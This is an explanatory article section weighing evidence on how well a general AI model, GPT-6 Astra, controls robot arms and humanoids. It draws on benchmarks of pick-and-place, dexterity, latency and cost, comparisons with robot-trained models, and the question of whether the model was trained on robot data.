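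Conventional software converts each gripper position into joint angles, a calculation called inverse kinematics. For a flat arm with two segments of lengths L₁ and L₂, a gripper target at (x, y) determines how far the elbow must bend, θ:

cos θ = (x² + y² − L₁² − L₂²) / (2L₁L₂)

If both segments are 30 cm long and the target is 30 cm out and 30 cm up, the right-hand side of the equation is zero and the elbow bends by 90 degrees. Real arms have more joints, but the calculation still needs no training data. Astra has to determine from the images where the gripper should go and when it should close. RT-2 also relied on other software to control the joints, so this help isn't unusual.

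### Blocks, puzzle pieces and T-shirts

The most widely repeated results come from Robocurve, a start-up that tests leading AI models on real robots, according to its profile at the investor Y Combinator. GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports both figures, and 金融界's *GPT-6 Astra有害任务完成率62%，机械臂拼图仅成功2次* (2026) attributes them to Robocurve. The puzzle piece has to line up with its slot, which takes more precision than putting a block anywhere in a bowl.

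In *GPT-6 Astra Robots*, Blanco (2026) reports that a run cost $0.94 with Astra and $2.12 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and that both models failed at fine precision. Blanco calls the tester "OpenAI Robocurve", but Robocurve is a separate company.

Astra can also write a conventional robot-control program instead of steering the robot itself. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared the two methods on a real two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that sells AI training data. In the harder of two tests, the robot had to pick a named object out of three and put it in the correct one of two containers. Over 20 scenes, it succeeded 90% of the time when Astra steered from the camera images and 30% of the time when it ran a program Astra had written.

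The program usually identified the right object but nearly always failed with awkward shapes such as clamps, because its rules didn't cover them. Much of Astra's advantage therefore seems to come from looking at what has happened and adjusting. This counts slightly against Goldberg's approach of building robots from separate modules, although his group improves its programs in simulation before using them.

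The robotics company XDOF has tested a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on harder jobs. Its test has 16 tasks for real two-armed robots, and each model makes 30 attempts at each task while people check the results. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% and that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% two months later. The new version was the first model to tie a knot or unfold a T-shirt in this test. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts to unfold the T-shirt. Chance can't explain an improvement of over 21 percentage points across 480 attempts. But the two averages only compare versions of Astra, so they don't show whether Astra is better than a model trained on robot data.

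### Comparisons with robot-trained models

Galbot made that comparison in simulators, mainly against π0.5, Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model. It tested Astra alone and as a supervisor that reviewed π0.5's proposed movements and replaced those it judged wrong.

| Simulated test | Attempts per method | Astra alone | Astra supervising π0.5 | π0.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab: mostly picking up and placing objects | 50 | 98% | 92% | 36% |
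| RoboDojo: two-armed tasks, including folding clothes | 50 | 26% | 48% | 16% (published result) |
| RoboCasa: a mobile robot doing household tasks | 75 | 33% | 39% | 23% |

These results depend partly on the choice of comparison models and tasks. π0.5 had no training on the test tasks in RoboLab. It was trained on them in RoboDojo, but Galbot deliberately chose six of the ten tasks from the group where π0.5 had done worst, which left a lot of room for improvement.

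On simple RoboCasa tasks that π0.5 had been trained on, it succeeded in 13 of 25 attempts and Astra succeeded in 7. On longer tasks that combined steps in ways π0.5 had not seen, Astra succeeded in 14 of 25 and π0.5 in 1. Training on robot data had given π0.5 useful movements, while Astra's broader knowledge helped it work out what an unfamiliar task required.

This is good evidence against the strongest form of the data-gap argument. If a general model can supply the plan, developers may not need to record every combination of task, object and room, but they may still need recordings of the movements themselves. When Astra supervised π0.5 in RoboDojo, π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the steps and Astra supplied the other 14.4%, yet the pair succeeded about three times as often as π0.5 had in its published results.

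One trial in a separate disk-stacking test shows how a few corrections can matter so much. π0.5 was about to release a disk that was still above the stack. Astra delayed the release, lowered the disk until it touched the stack, and handed control back, which kept the mistake from compounding. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that in another test, having Astra review a robot model's movements raised its success rate from 5.83% to 25.83% without new data or retraining.

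Nvidia's results on RoboLab-120 are less one-sided than Galbot's. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 66.3% when it generated movements directly. Specialised robot models reached 51%. Galbot's ten tasks were probably easier for Astra than Nvidia's full set.

These were also simulations, and a factory may need knowledge that no general dataset contains. The MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake points out that companies with robots on factory floors collect data specific to each site (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). This is a reasonable objection to replacing robot companies altogether, but a weaker defence of specialised models in unfamiliar places, where π0.5 did badly.

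### Fingers and tight fits

Astra did much worse when it had to control fingers directly. On ten simulated tasks with dexterous hands, its average score was 16.6 out of 100, including credit for partial progress. π0.5, trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, scored 44.2, and the two together scored 61.6. Astra's fingers sometimes pushed an object away as they closed. It once reported placing an egg upright when the egg was lying on its side.

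Galbot then started some trials with the object already in the hand, so it didn't have to be picked up first. Astra and a policy trained by reinforcement learning each had to keep turning a block from the same starting positions. Neither dropped the block in five runs, but the trained policy kept it close to the required angle 63.5% of the time, compared with 4.4% for Astra. With a cylinder, the figures were 76.9% and 0.5%.

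A hand can keep turning an object only if some fingers let go and take a new grip while the others support it, but Astra mostly held on. The hand was capable of the movement, since the trained policy succeeded with the same simulated hand. That policy had learned the skill by trial and error and Astra hadn't, which supports the explanation that AI advances faster where practice is easy to get. The comparison somewhat favours the trained policy, which acted at every step and had practised from four of the block's five starting positions.

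The failures with the puzzle pieces are harder to explain. Astra may have misjudged the position, the arm may have been too imprecise, or the task may have needed a sense of touch. Having a person steer the same arm would help tell these causes apart.

Precision has improved since then. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks into an index that compares robot-control systems by their odds of success. On precision tasks, the leading system's odds rose 21-fold between August and November 2026, after a year without measurable progress. Odds can make a change look larger than it is, since a 21-fold rise takes a 50% chance to about 95%. If the benchmarks used the same robots throughout, better hands can't explain the gain. Language models now hold the top two places in the index, but most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

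### Minutes of thought for seconds of movement

Astra took 18.56 seconds to make a single decision in one test that 数智前线 describes, and putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55. Toropov's attempts cost about $5 each. The tasks and set-ups differ, so there is no standard price for a robot task, but even Robocurve's $0.94 is a lot to pay for moving one block.

According to an article by 数智前线, a BMW production line loads a part every 37 seconds. Astra takes 18.56 seconds to make a decision, so two decisions would take slightly longer than that.

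Walking leaves even less time. Galbot asked Astra to generate detailed movements for a simulated humanoid, with 1,625 numbers describing each half-second, and a separate controller tried to carry them out. None of Astra's five attempts at an obstacle course reached the goal, while a specialised system finished in 13 seconds. Astra's last attempt covered 30 seconds of movement and needed 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each. The calls took about two and three-quarter hours in total, and the simulator repeatedly paused to wait for them, which a real robot can't do halfway through a step.

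机器之心 reports that an attempt to have Astra control a four-legged robot at 50 commands a second lasted five seconds. That rate allows 0.02 seconds per command, less than 1/900 of the 18.56 seconds above.

The delay comes largely from running a very large model, so it isn't evidence that robots lack data or good hands. It is consistent with Moravec's view that movement requires a lot of fast computation. Faster chips or smaller models may shorten the delay. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that robots would probably still need a small model on board in case the internet connection failed. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thought one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement.

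If progress continues at the pace seen since September, Playground projects that the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. Each task would take minutes and cost about $12. The forecast is based on only three months of progress. For many household jobs, a person would still charge less than $12 for the same few minutes.

### Humanoids with borrowed balance

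General models get much further with humanoids when another controller controls the body. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra could send a Unitree G1 commands to turn, stop or walk forward for up to 1.5 seconds, and the manufacturer's software moved the legs. The walking speed was fixed at 0.15 metres a second, so one command moved the robot at most 22.5 cm. For work at a table, the researchers locked the robot's legs and waist, and both successful runs took over an hour.

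HomeBody extends this arrangement by having Astra, a general-purpose model, direct a humanoid through a library of movement skills. Astra selects the skill each task requires, and the skill produces the coordinated movement.

*ATLAS* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in a similar role, so the method doesn't depend on one company's model. The system received a written instruction and one video of a person doing a task. The robot ran a controller that had already learned whole-body movement. Its tasks included carrying a box, and picking up rubbish on the way to a sofa and putting it in a bin.

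Such controllers often learn in simulators, as SONIC and the *SuperMimic* policy did. So a humanoid directed by Claude or Astra can still depend on simulated practice for its balance, even if the general model has never practised walking. Galbot's results fit this division of work between model and controller. With pretrained whole-body controllers, Astra beat the published results of three reinforcement-learning methods on 13 of 30 simulated humanoid tasks, but it couldn't generate a reliable walk by itself.

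General models can also learn from a little practice without changing their weights. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which each model gets five practice attempts per task with a simulated G1 humanoid. The model then faces ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it wrote during practice. This tests whether a model can put what it learned into words or a program. Balance and finger control may be hard to pass on that way, because people struggle to describe them.

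### What was Astra trained on?

The explanation for these results depends on whether OpenAI trained Astra on robot data. Vedder writes that Astra was the first publicly released model of its kind pretrained on both first-person video and data from teleoperated robots. But the only source he cites in that sentence is Robocurve's test, which measured what Astra could do and did not examine how it was trained.

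机器之心 and 数智前线 say that Astra controls robots without special robot training, but neither establishes what was in OpenAI's pretraining data. 数智前线 quotes Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, as saying that his company did not train the model before it controlled a Unitree robot. OpenAI could still have included robot recordings in pretraining.

OpenAI had a source of such recordings. It started building a robot-data laboratory in San Francisco in February 2025, and about 100 people later worked there in three shifts, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), which cites Business Insider. This makes Vedder's claim plausible but does not confirm it.

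OpenAI's account to Shao is weak evidence that it did not train Astra heavily on robot recordings to prepare it for robotics. The company said its researchers had expected, at the start of 2026, to make progress in robotics by building on video-generating models such as Sora. They changed course after general models proved useful on robots. That result should have surprised them less if OpenAI had trained Astra heavily on such recordings.

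Claude's progress is also hard to explain with a dataset that only OpenAI had. Playground credits both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 with the recent acceleration. Anthropic may have added robot data too, but it is at least as plausible that both models improved at spatial reasoning. Williams notes that people tried Astra on robots because it had become so good at 3D modelling, which OpenAI had demonstrated with a house and a car transmission.

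If Vedder is right, Astra is partly a very large robot model, and its success supports the case for collecting more recorded experience. If he is wrong, general training can replace much of the robot data needed to recognise objects, plan and correct mistakes, just as human text gave the mathematics models a starting point for practice. Even then, Astra would probably have started with some knowledge of tools, hands and robots from web pages and pictures.

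The model's trouble with turning objects in the hand is evidence that this skill takes practice, whichever account is right, because whatever OpenAI put into the training data did not teach it. The dispute matters more for explaining the model's successes. OpenAI could test what caused them by training two smaller models that differ only in whether they learn from egocentric and teleoperated recordings, then giving both the same robot and the same unfamiliar tasks.
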